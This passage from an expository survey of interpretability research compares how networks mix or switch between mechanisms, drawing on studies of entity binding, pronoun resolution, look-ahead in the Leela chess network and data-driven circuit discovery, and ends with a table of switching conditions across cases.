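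The ablations are consistent with the interventions. Removing the lexical term barely affects the fit when the target comes first, and removing the reflexive term has little effect when it comes last. Replacing the bell curve with a sharp peak lowers the average to 0.85, so the formula must also include the imprecision of the positional signal. Fits for a second task and for Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.92 to 0.95.

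Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed that the lexical signal gets stronger when it points close to the positional group and weaker when it points close to the reflexive one. The formula leaves out these interactions because each weight depends only on its own mechanism's position. Adding them would improve the score only slightly, since replacing the bell curve with the positional signal measured in the network raised it only to between 0.96 and 0.98.

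The balance between the mechanisms shifts when enough filler text separates the groups. The researchers inserted sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time. The pattern hardly changed until the prompt was more than ten times its original length. Beyond that, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became more diffuse. At 10,000 tokens of padding, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest that this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long text. They tested only one small model, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

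### Why this is a mixture

The formula gives every input three contributions and changes their sizes gradually along the list, instead of assigning each input to one mechanism. The switching condition consists of two properties that anyone can read off the prompt before running the model, namely the group's position in the list and the target's place in the group. (Researchers have also found circuits that differ with position in a list, which a later section covers.)

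The fit alone doesn't rule out a partition, because the formula predicts averages over 150 interventions. If the network followed position alone on 50 of them and the lexical mechanism alone on the other 100, the average would also look like a mixture.

Another experiment by Gur-Arieh and colleagues is evidence against this. They chose inputs on which position and one of the other mechanisms pick out the same group. If the network followed position alone on some of these inputs, its answers there should still scatter over neighbouring groups in the middle of the list. Instead, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the answer on which the two mechanisms agreed. The other mechanism's sharper signal seems to correct the blurred positional signal within a single run, which would also explain how models retrieve the right item from the middle of a list when no one intervenes.

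More direct evidence comes from inside single attention heads. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing a vector called a query with that token's key, and attends most to the tokens with the highest scores. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, studied heads in Llama-3.1-8B that find the right box in a list of nine objects and boxes. They identified two or three directions that carry a group's place in the list and nine or ten that carry the identity of the object. The score then splits into a sum:

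score = part from order + part from identity + remainder

Such a split is always mathematically possible, so the evidence comes from the size of the parts and the effect of changing them. In one prompt that Lee and colleagues show, both order and identity contribute to the scores. When they swapped the order directions between the correct box and another box, some of the attention moved to the other box. Swapping the identity directions also moved some of it, and swapping both moved most of it. Random directions had a negligible effect. One head can therefore use both kinds of information on the same input, although the two leave a remainder unexplained.

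### Different designs, different weights

The weights also depend on how a model is built. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the interventions on 22 models, which differ in how they supply attention with information about word order. Thirteen use the standard method, rotary positional encoding, the same way in every layer. The other nine vary it between layers, and some of them omit it from certain layers.

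Position has the largest share of the three mechanisms in all 13 standard models, and the lexical or reflexive mechanism does in all nine others. Among answers that match one of the three, position accounts for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in the smallest Gemma-4 model. However, 6.5% to 43% of all answers match neither a mechanism nor the model's answer before the intervention. If many of these are near misses of the positional answer, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, counting only exact matches understates the role of position.

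The 22 models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models that another team had trained with the same settings. In one of them, half of the layers attend only to a window of 128 tokens, and only those layers receive positional encoding. Position explained 10% of this model's answers on the box task, compared with 18% for the standard model, while the lexical share was 69%, compared with 57%. A simple classifier could read an item's place in the list from the standard model's internal state 95% of the time, but only 83% of the time from the altered model's. It could read the identity of the paired object about 99% of the time in both. Limiting the window without removing any positional encoding did not produce the shift.

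The altered model was much better at returning several values stored under one label (81% against 35%), but worse at picking one of four labels that share half their words (57% against 85%). A model that relies more on the content of a label is more likely to confuse it with similar labels.

### When another mechanism adds nothing

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of formula to a different retrieval problem. The prompts introduce a person with a pronoun, mention somebody else, and then return to the original person. In one prompt, a technician who uses "they" has a bad day, a customer who uses "she" is full of energy, and the last sentence leaves a blank for the technician's pronoun.

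The right answer is "they". People find this easy, but the sentence about the customer lowers the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 83% to 51%. Trinley and colleagues consider three mechanisms. Group binding retrieves the pronoun that goes with the technician (they), recency repeats the latest pronoun (she), and stereotype supplies the pronoun that the model associates with the occupation (he). If these predict the pronouns g, r and s, the logit of a pronoun a is

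logit(a) = w_G × 1{a = g} + w_R[r] × 1{a = r} + w_S[s] × 1{a = s}

The formula has seven adjustable numbers, one for group binding and three each for recency and stereotype. Its similarity to the measured distributions was between 0.915 and 0.995 in ten models. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the three mechanisms together account for almost all the behaviour.

The scores are less impressive than they look because, with only three possible answers, any two distributions tend to be fairly similar. If a network gives the pronouns probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, a formula that always predicts one third for each scores 0.95. In a list of 20 items, with 60% on one item and the rest spread evenly, a uniform guess would score 0.72. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a uniform baseline and a separate test set, but Trinley and colleagues report neither for their mixture. Their mixture also has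 at most 27 combinations of g, r and s to fit, compared with 8,000 in the earlier study.

Often a single mechanism does nearly as well as all three together. In OLMo-2-1B, the stereotype term alone scores 0.991, compared with 0.995 for the full formula. This model associates all 60 occupations with "he", so its stereotype term is a constant preference for "he" and involves no retrieval.

In OLMo-2-13B, removing group binding raises the similarity from 0.953 to 0.975. Trinley and colleagues take this to mean that group binding can add noise. But setting w_G to zero turns the full formula into the smaller one, so the full formula's best fit to the same data can't be worse. Removing recency and stereotype while keeping group binding also raises the score, to 0.959, so by the same reasoning those two terms would be noise as well. More likely, the fitting procedure did not find the best weights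 for the full formula, or the scores come from different data.

With a perfect fitting procedure, adding a mechanism to the formula would never lower its score on the training data, even if the network didn't use that mechanism. A high score for the whole formula is therefore not evidence for any one mechanism in it. The evidence for a mechanism is how much worse the formula fits new data without it. For lists, removing the reflexive term lowers the similarity on combinations not used for fitting by 0.26 when the target comes first. For pronouns, removing group binding never lowers it by more than 0.024. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that some other single mechanism might explain the pronouns as well as their three do.

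## A chess network: looking ahead in some positions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote their own lists, so they could test retrieval from every place in a list. Researchers can't test a chess network on every position, so they have to choose some, and their choice affects which mechanism they find. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, reported that a network looks ahead, meaning it represents moves it could play later and uses them to choose its next one. They tested this on positions where looking ahead should be especially useful.

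The network comes from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The full engine combines the network with a search program that tries out sequences of moves, but Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone. The network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position after a single pass through its 15 layers. A slightly smaller Leela network, without the search program, has reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs' ratings but below those of the best human players.

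Leela is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so each square has its own internal state. The logit for a move depends only on the final states of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela might store information about future moves in the same places.

### The square of a move not yet played

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White plays a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If Leela looks ahead here, the state of h4 should matter before any rook is there.

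To test this, they ran interchange interventions on one square at a time, using a source position in which they had altered one piece so that the first move no longer worked. They measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. In layer 10, copying the state of the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the state of the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

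The twelfth attention head in layer 12 (L12H12) often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. A single number in the head's attention pattern controls this path. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 attention values to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to compute where a piece could move after the third move. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they took the heads for the piece that makes that move and blocked their attention to the move's target square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

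The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's internal state, to predict the third move's target square. Using the state after layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. A probe can read information that the network never uses, so the main evidence for look-ahead comes from the interventions.

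### Choosing positions that call for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move, and kept 22,500 that passed three filters:

- A much weaker network gives each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weaker network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The first filter removes puzzles that simple rules of thumb can solve. The second is needed because if Leela chooses the wrong move, nobody knows which future moves to look for inside it. The third leaves only one expected reply, and therefore a single third move to look for.

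They selected the altered positions in a similar way. From a few hundred small changes to each puzzle, they kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% but barely affected the weaker network. Both the inputs and the interventions are therefore biased towards whatever Leela does that the weaker network can't do.

These are sensible choices for showing that a mechanism exists, and the paper explicitly doesn't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In a post with the same title as the paper, Jenner (2024) reports that results on ordinary puzzles were noisy and the effects often small. Removing the puzzles that the weaker network could solve made the results cleaner right away. In a comment, Jenner adds that, anecdotally, the mechanisms are much less common in random positions.

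In a piecewise description, this evidence covers only one region. That region contains 2.5% of the puzzles, and puzzles are already unusual positions. However, the researchers tested only these puzzles, and Leela may also look ahead in many of the ones they removed. If a weaker network solves a puzzle with a simple rule, that doesn't show that Leela uses the same rule. When Leela fails a puzzle, it may have looked ahead along the wrong line.

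The filters also raised the share of puzzles in which the first two moves have the same target square from 47% to 83%. In these puzzles, the player usually sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it, so the averages mostly describe sacrifices. In the other 17%, the effects were generally weaker, and the comparison for L12H12 reversed: removing the single attention value had less effect than removing the other 4,095.

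### Different heads for different lines of play

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square and the third on another, as in the example with the knight and the rook. In a 123 puzzle, all three squares differ, and in a 122 puzzle, the third move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to.

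L12H12 is the most important head in 112 puzzles. No single head has a strong effect in 122 or 123 puzzles, so Leela may rely on many heads at once there. In longer puzzles, L12H12 is more important when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, is more important when it doesn't.

The target square of the fifth move, which is the player's third, also affects the first move in most kinds of puzzle. The seventh move has a small effect, and a probe on Leela predicts its target square only slightly better than a probe on a random network. Cruz thinks this is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

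L12H12 seems to respond to the same patterns later in a line. It carries information back from the fifth move's square when the third and fourth moves share a target, much as it does from the third move's square when the first two moves share one. There are exceptions, such as the pattern 12334, but the overall regularity suggests that Leela reuses a mechanism at different distances.

Look-ahead itself therefore seems to have a piecewise description, but its switching condition is harder to determine than the one for paired names and objects, which anyone can read off the prompt. Someone has to solve a chess position to know whether it is a 112 or a 123. Leela can't use that label as a switch before it has worked out at least part of the line, so the label probably stands in for features of the position that nobody has identified.

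### Active look-ahead that doesn't decide the move

Leela can also look ahead and then play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, stopping at an intermediate layer gave the winning move, but running the full network did not. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves.

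The signs of look-ahead are still there in the forgotten puzzles. A probe predicts the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Removing the one attention value in L12H12 again lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. In one puzzle, removing it lowers the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead was supporting that move even though Leela would have played a different one.

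The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87% of forgotten puzzles, and Leela replaces the winning move with a quiet one in 68% of them. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards safe play in the late layers. When they changed the state after layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This supports their explanation less than it seems to. On a general set of puzzles, Leela with the same push also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the push does more than recover solutions Leela had already found. Any push towards aggressive moves should help when the answer is usually a sacrifice. The evidence that look-ahead can be active without deciding the move is stronger, because it doesn't depend on why the late layers favour a different move.

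### What could happen in quiet positions

None of these experiments shows what Leela does in a quiet position, where neither side has a forcing capture, check or threat. At least three descriptions fit the puzzle results.

Leela might switch look-ahead on when a position requires it and otherwise rely on simpler rules. This would be a switch.

Look-ahead might instead always run but rarely determine the move. Jenner favours this explanation in Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), guessing that it is hard for a network to turn a circuit off completely. In many positions, simpler rules would already determine the move, so removing look-ahead would not change it. This would be a mixture, and the forgotten puzzles support the main part of it by showing that look-ahead can run without controlling the output.

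The third possibility is pattern recognition. A commenter on Jenner's post argues that Leela could learn that a knight move to g6 tends to win when the king is on h8, the king's escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. This pattern depends on whether h4 is available to the rook, so damaging the state of h4 would hurt Leela's play even if it never looked ahead.

The descriptions make different predictions for quiet positions:

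| Description | Can a probe read the third move? | Effect of blocking information from its target square |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead switched on when needed | No, or much less often | None |
| Look-ahead always active | Yes | Changes the state of the first move's square, but rarely the move played |
| Pattern recognition | If the continuation is familiar | Lowers the move's log odds only if a familiar pattern depends on that square |

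Whether look-ahead appears active in a position can depend on what researchers measure. Suppose look-ahead adds 1.5 to the log odds of a move. Removing it would lower the move's probability from 50% to 18%, but only from 99% to 96% in a position where simpler rules also support the move. If researchers recorded only which move Leela plays, they would see no change in the second position, and look-ahead would appear to be off there. If they recorded log odds, they would see the same contribution in both positions.

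The test is hard to run because quiet positions usually allow several good replies, which leaves no single third move to look for. Researchers could pick quiet positions in which Leela gives one reply and one follow-up more than 50% probability each, but that would again restrict the inputs. If they found no look-ahead in other positions, the reason might just be that the method doesn't work there.

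Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, shows one way to compare tactical and quiet play. The network, Maia-3, imitates human players and takes a skill rating as an input. Litman removed each attention head in turn and measured the effect on a fork (a move that attacks two pieces at once) and on a quiet move in the same position. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by less for quiet moves. The increase was no larger for mates in three than for mates in one, so it doesn't seem to measure how far ahead the network looks. The quiet moves came from positions that contain a fork, and Maia-3 is a different network from Leela, so we can't use the result to choose between the three descriptions of Leela.

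Quiet positions also don't help much to distinguish look-ahead from pattern recognition, because little or no effect there can be consistent with both. The commenter proposes training a network to predict both the best move and whether a position leads to a forced mate, while leaving one tactical pattern out of the mate examples. A network that follows the moves to their end should still recognise those mates, while one that relies on stored patterns should miss them. Jenner replies that look-ahead and pattern recognition lie on a spectrum, and expects a network to recognise the mates anyway if the missing pattern is narrow. Cruz likewise can't tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Leela reuses L12H12 at different distances, which suggests something more general than one rule per tactic, but this shows how information moves between squares, not how Leela produced that information.

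### Claims that a network searches

Search usually means comparing different lines of play as well as looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues don't claim to have shown that Leela makes such comparisons. In the interview, Jenner mentions an informal test on a few puzzles with two ways to start a winning attack. Interfering with one of the moves left Leela's estimate of its chances high, but interfering with both lowered it sharply, as if either line were enough to win.

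Cruz tested the idea more systematically, using puzzles in which Leela gives at least 30% probability to each of two first moves. Replacing the state of the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as expected if Leela compares the two lines. However, only about 600 of 4 million puzzles met the test's strict conditions.

For ordinary games there is only indirect evidence. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the computation of a newer Leela network into small features and finds the 100 that most influence each of its top two moves. In random positions from real games, the overlap between the two sets corresponds to about 13 shared features. The network therefore handles candidate moves largely in parallel, but this needn't involve any future moves. Leela computes each move's logit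 from the move's start and end squares, which already encourages separate features.

The experiments support a claim about tactical puzzles that have a predictable reply and that Leela solves but a much weaker network doesn't. In these puzzles, information about the player's second move helps determine the first, most clearly when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. "Leela searches" is therefore too broad a claim, as is "Leela looks ahead" without a stated range of inputs. A claim that Leela doesn't look ahead also needs a stated range, because a researcher who tested only quiet positions might find no look-ahead and wrongly conclude that Leela never uses it.

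## Sorting the examples of one task by the circuit they use

Jenner and colleagues used a weaker chess network to pick out positions where they expected look-ahead. Researchers who study language models usually start from a task, such as addition, and look for the one circuit that performs it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that this usual method can hide differences between examples. They then try sorting the examples before looking for circuits.

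### What averaging hides

The usual method treats a network as a set of components joined by edges, where an edge carries one component's output to another. It gives every edge e an attribution score on every example x. The score estimates how much the answer would change if that edge carried its activity from an altered prompt. The method then averages the scores over all n examples and keeps the edges with the highest averages:

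s(e) = (1/n) × Σ s(e, x)

Suppose a network handles half of the examples one way and half another way, and three of its edges get these scores:

| Edge | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| q | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| r | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages are identical, so they don't show that p and q are never used together. A circuit with all three edges also passes the usual test, because it contains the edges needed for each example.

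That test is circuit faithfulness, which Rai and colleagues compute as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full network) − m(nothing))

Here m is the right answer's lead over wrong answers, in logits, and "nothing" means that every edge carries its activity from the altered prompt. If the lead is 6 for the full network, −2 for "nothing" and 4 for the circuit, faithfulness is (4 + 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more than the full network does, and it can fall below 0.

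### One circuit for two tasks

To see what happens when a dataset does contain two mechanisms, Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks. Half of the 600 prompts were sums of two numbers, and the other half were entity binding prompts. In one of these, a medicine is in box D and a rose is in box C, and the prompt ends partway through a sentence about what box D contains. The network should complete it with "medicine". They looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, and allowed each circuit 5% of the network's edges.

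| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. High circuit faithfulness is therefore not evidence that a network uses a single mechanism.

The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the other two. Of its edges, 28% belong to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the arithmetic circuit, 55% only to the entity binding circuit and 2% to neither. All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed one contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit. It still matches the arithmetic circuit's score, so a circuit within the 5% limit can evidently include two mechanisms.

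Rai and colleagues tested this attribution method on ten combinations of a model and a pair of tasks, and the mixed circuit never scored below 0.46 on either task. With a cruder method, the circuit for the mixture of arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 and 0.08, so it covered only one of them. Averaging can merge two mechanisms, but doesn't always.

A rare mechanism is more likely to disappear from the circuit. If an edge has a score of 1 on one example in 100 and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.01, and hundreds of less important edges may rank above it. The circuit could then leave out the mechanism and still have high average faithfulness.

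### Trying a circuit on another version of its task

The more practical question is whether a single task can contain several mechanisms, since nobody studying addition would deliberately mix in questions about boxes. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks and found a separate circuit for each variant. The tasks were arithmetic, entity binding, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names), and indirect object identification, a standard test case in interpretability.

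A typical prompt for indirect object identification is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The network should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. One variant adds a third person, another replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y", and others change the order of the names.

The researchers then tested circuits on variants that differ in one respect. For a circuit from variant i, the shortfall on variant j is

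shortfall = (faithfulness of j's own circuit on j) − (faithfulness of i's circuit on j)

They counted the transfer as a failure if the shortfall was larger than a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. These are the results for 136 pairs of variants across three models:

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
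| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for about three quarters of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task.

For the 86 one-way pairs, Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. Another possible explanation is that some circuits perform poorly. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for lists of three boxes scores 0.41 on its own prompts and between 0.40 and 0.47 on lists of four to eight. It works about as well on the longer lists as on its own, but it fails the transfer test on each of them because the circuits found for those lists score at least 0.73. Counting its pair with lists of two boxes, this circuit accounts for six of the 86 one-way pairs.

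The largest difference that Rai and colleagues highlight depends on the position of the relevant item. They gave Qwen lists of eight boxes and varied which one the prompt asked about:

| Position asked about | Circuit from position 1 | Circuit from position 8 | Circuit from the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
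| 5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

On questions about the eighth and last box, faithfulness is 0.93 with that position's own circuit and 0.27 with the circuit from the first position. (The paper's main text also gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own prompts, but the detailed results give 0.80.) Most of the decline in the first circuit's faithfulness occurs at the last position. The last position's circuit works well at every position, so that position may need some additional components but not a separate mechanism.

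A gradual change could also produce such a failure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found three retrieval mechanisms whose weights change with position in a list. A component that contributes a little at the first position and a lot at the last may miss the 5% limit at the first, so a circuit found there would leave it out. The transfer test therefore can't distinguish a switch from a mixture whose weights change.

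### The seven pairs that fail both ways

Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that transfer in neither direction as their best evidence for different mechanisms, but two of these pairs are weaker evidence. Both compare position 8 in Qwen with another position, 3 in one pair and 4 in the other. At position 3, the circuit from position 8 scores 0.96, where 1 would match the full network's behaviour. It counts as a failure because position 3's own circuit scores 1.08, even though that is further from 1. At position 4, the circuit from position 8 falls short by 5.9 percentage points, just above the noise floor of 5.3.

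The noise floor is also probably too low. It allows for a different choice of test prompts but not for a different choice of the prompts used to find the circuit. The second choice matters, because circuits found on two separate halves of the same variant have an overlap of only 0.58. (Overlap here is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.)

Other pairs are more convincing. In GPT-2, the circuit for ordinary names scores 0.56 on prompts with "Person X" and "Person Y", where their own circuit scores 0.83. The "Person X" circuit scores 0.60 on prompts with ordinary names, where their own circuit scores 0.73. Circuits for these two kinds of prompt fail to transfer in either direction in all three models. In Llama, the circuits for the first and eighth positions also fail to transfer in either direction. One scores 0.52 where the prompts' own circuit scores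 0.91, and the other scores 0.79 where the prompts' own circuit scores 0.97.

Even these results show only that the circuits differ. Different circuits can implement the same mechanism.

### Grouping the examples first

The transfer test requires a researcher to guess which differences between prompts matter. Rai and colleagues therefore propose *data-driven circuit discovery*, which groups the examples by how the network processes them and then finds a circuit for each group. Their version works as follows:

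1. Compute the attribution score of every edge on each example. This gives one long list of numbers per example, with about 32,000 entries for GPT-2 and about a million for Llama.
2. Turn each list into ones and zeros. The edges with the largest scores get a 1 until they account for 99% of the example's total attribution, ignoring signs, and the rest get a 0.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the lists vary most.
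4. Sort the examples into clusters with k-means, a standard method that puts each example in the cluster with the nearest average.
5. Run the usual circuit-finding method on each cluster separately.

In the invented example with edges p, q and r, each example in the first half becomes (1, 0, 1) and each example in the second half becomes (0, 1, 1). These vectors preserve the difference that averaging removed, so the method finds two circuits, one with p and r and the other with q and r.

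When the researchers mixed examples from different tasks, every cluster in all three models contained examples of only one task. The method set the number of clusters automatically and had no information about which task an example came from. In GPT-2, it divided a mixture of indirect object and sequence completion prompts into seven clusters. Most of the resulting circuits worked well on one task and had scores near zero on the other. When the researchers instead divided the prompts at random into groups of the same sizes, the resulting circuits worked about equally well on both tasks.

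This is a fairly easy test, because prompts for different tasks are worded differently. A method that compared only wording might sort them just as well, and a comparison with random groups can't rule that out. The clusters for list positions are better evidence, because those prompts differ only in which box they ask about. In Llama, one cluster contained 74 prompts, all about the first box, and another contained 82, of which 67 were about the eighth and the rest about the seventh. The middle positions were mixed. The method also failed to separate lists with commas from lists with full stops, so it doesn't pick up every difference in the text.

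### Clusters compared with random groups

Within a task, Rai and colleagues had to set the number of clusters in advance to match the number of variants, because the automatic rule typically produced about ten clusters where there were only two or three variants. The method still didn't use labels showing which variant each example belonged to, but it did use the number of variants, which a researcher exploring a new dataset wouldn't know.

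With this help, it did well on the seven pairs that transfer in neither direction. All the indirect object examples in these pairs and 87 to 99% of the entity binding examples fell into clusters where their own variant was the majority, compared with 50% for random assignment.

The circuits from these clusters were less clearly distinct. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits worked on different variants, and a fifth pair showed the same pattern more weakly. Random groups also produced such a split in two of the seven. For the pairs that transfer in one or both directions, the clusters were not reliably better than random groups.

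A boundary between clusters is not by itself evidence of different mechanisms. In sequence completion, all the circuits transfer in both directions, yet the simplest variant accounted for 189 of the 196 prompts in one GPT-2 cluster and 199 of the 200 in one Llama cluster. Rai and colleagues call their clusters hypotheses, which is fair because each one still needs a test of whether its circuit works better inside the cluster than outside.

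### Families of prompts in indirect object identification

It is also possible to trace a separate circuit for every prompt and then see which circuits resemble each other. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, did this for indirect object identification. They wrote 3,000 prompts, with 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders:

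- ABBA: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- BABA: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

A is the indirect object and B is the subject, so the answer is "Mary" both times.

Their method starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. For each attention head among them, it looks for a small set of signals from earlier components that made the head attend to a particular word. It removes the most important signals one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. It then repeats the search on the components that sent those signals. The result is a circuit for a single prompt, with each edge labeled by the kind of signal it carries.

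The circuits form families that differ between models. In GPT-2 small, they split cleanly by name order, into ABBA and BABA. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they group by wording and show little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma-2-2B, they group only weakly by either, and the circuits for one template are hardly more alike than those for the whole dataset. Franco and colleagues conclude that none of the three models has a single circuit for the task.

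For GPT-2, this gives a piecewise description whose switching condition anyone can check by reading the prompt. Gemma's circuits also vary, but nobody has found the property they depend on.

GPT-2's two families have much in common, including the attention head that copies the right name to the output, but this head finds the name differently in each. In a BABA prompt, the answer is the second of the two names. Four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the copying head finds it by that mark. In an ABBA prompt, the answer comes first, so the mark can't identify it, and the copying head relies on more general signals about the structure of the sentence. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues regard the descriptions as suggestive rather than conclusive.

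The transfer test separates these two name orders less clearly. In GPT-2, the BABA circuit scores 0.55 on ABBA prompts, nearly as high as the ABBA circuit's 0.59. The ABBA circuit scores 0.52 on BABA prompts, well below the BABA circuit's 0.85 but not much below its own score on ABBA prompts. A likely reason for the disagreement is that Rai and colleagues record only which edges a circuit contains, while the two families often send different signals through the same components. When Franco and colleagues ignored the signals and compared only components or edges, their families were also less distinct.

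### How the size of the parts changes the answer

Whether the examples of a task share a circuit also depends on how finely researchers divide the network. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, traced circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models. They counted a part as shared if it appeared in the circuits of at least half of a task's examples. Shared parts made up 89% of a typical example's circuit when the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but 4% when they were single neurons.

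Rai and colleagues treat an MLP block as one component, which helps to reconcile the arithmetic results with the thousands of neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found, each active for its own pattern of numbers. The same block can be in the circuit for every sum while different neurons inside it compute different sums. A circuit that transfers between kinds of sum therefore doesn't show whether the same neurons are used for each.

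Li and Subramani also found that circuits made of whole components are barely specific to their task. Deleting the circuit for a different task lowered accuracy almost as much as deleting the task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. For circuits made of neurons, the difference was 29 points. The result for whole components is compatible with the finding that an arithmetic circuit is useless for entity binding, because that experiment kept only the circuit, whereas Li and Subramani deleted it. Suppose both tasks need the same MLP block and each also needs its own attention head. Deleting the arithmetic circuit removes the shared block, and keeping only the arithmetic circuit removes the head that entity binding needs, so entity binding fails either way.

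Low overlap between two circuits is weak evidence of different mechanisms, because the attribution method can matter more than the task. Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits of whole components for the same task, and the two circuits had an overlap of 0.23. When they used one of those methods on different tasks, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. Researchers who group examples by attribution scores could therefore get different groups if they computed the scores another way.

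## How to find and test a switching condition

The evidence for the switching condition is much stronger in some of the six cases so far than in others. A seventh case comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether language models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms. The researchers grouped tokens into bands by frequency, and the circuits they found for the bands looked different but did the same job.

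| Case | What selects the mechanism | Sharp or graded | Who chose the division | Test it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Distance between a and b on each circle | Graded | Researchers, from a formula | With one circle left, the network failed at the predicted distances |
| Three-number addition | No stated property | Sharp | A greedy algorithm | High accuracy, but on the interventions that drew the regions |
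| Arithmetic in language models | Ranges, remainders and digits, separately for each neuron | Graded, with overlaps | Researchers chose the kinds of rule, and a procedure matched neurons to them | Deleting a problem's own rules did more damage than deleting others |
| Paired names and objects | Position in the list and within the group | Graded | Researchers chose the formula, and a fitted curve set the weights | Predicted interventions not used for fitting |
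| Chess | Unknown | Unknown | Researchers, with a weaker network as a filter | Interventions on the squares of future moves, in selected puzzles only |
| Sorted examples of one task | Prompt variant, such as list position | Sharp | A clustering algorithm | Distinct circuits in four of the seven clearest pairs, against two for random groups |
| Rare and common tokens | Token frequency, as a hypothesis | Sharp | Researchers | None, because circuits and internal states from one frequency band also worked in the others |

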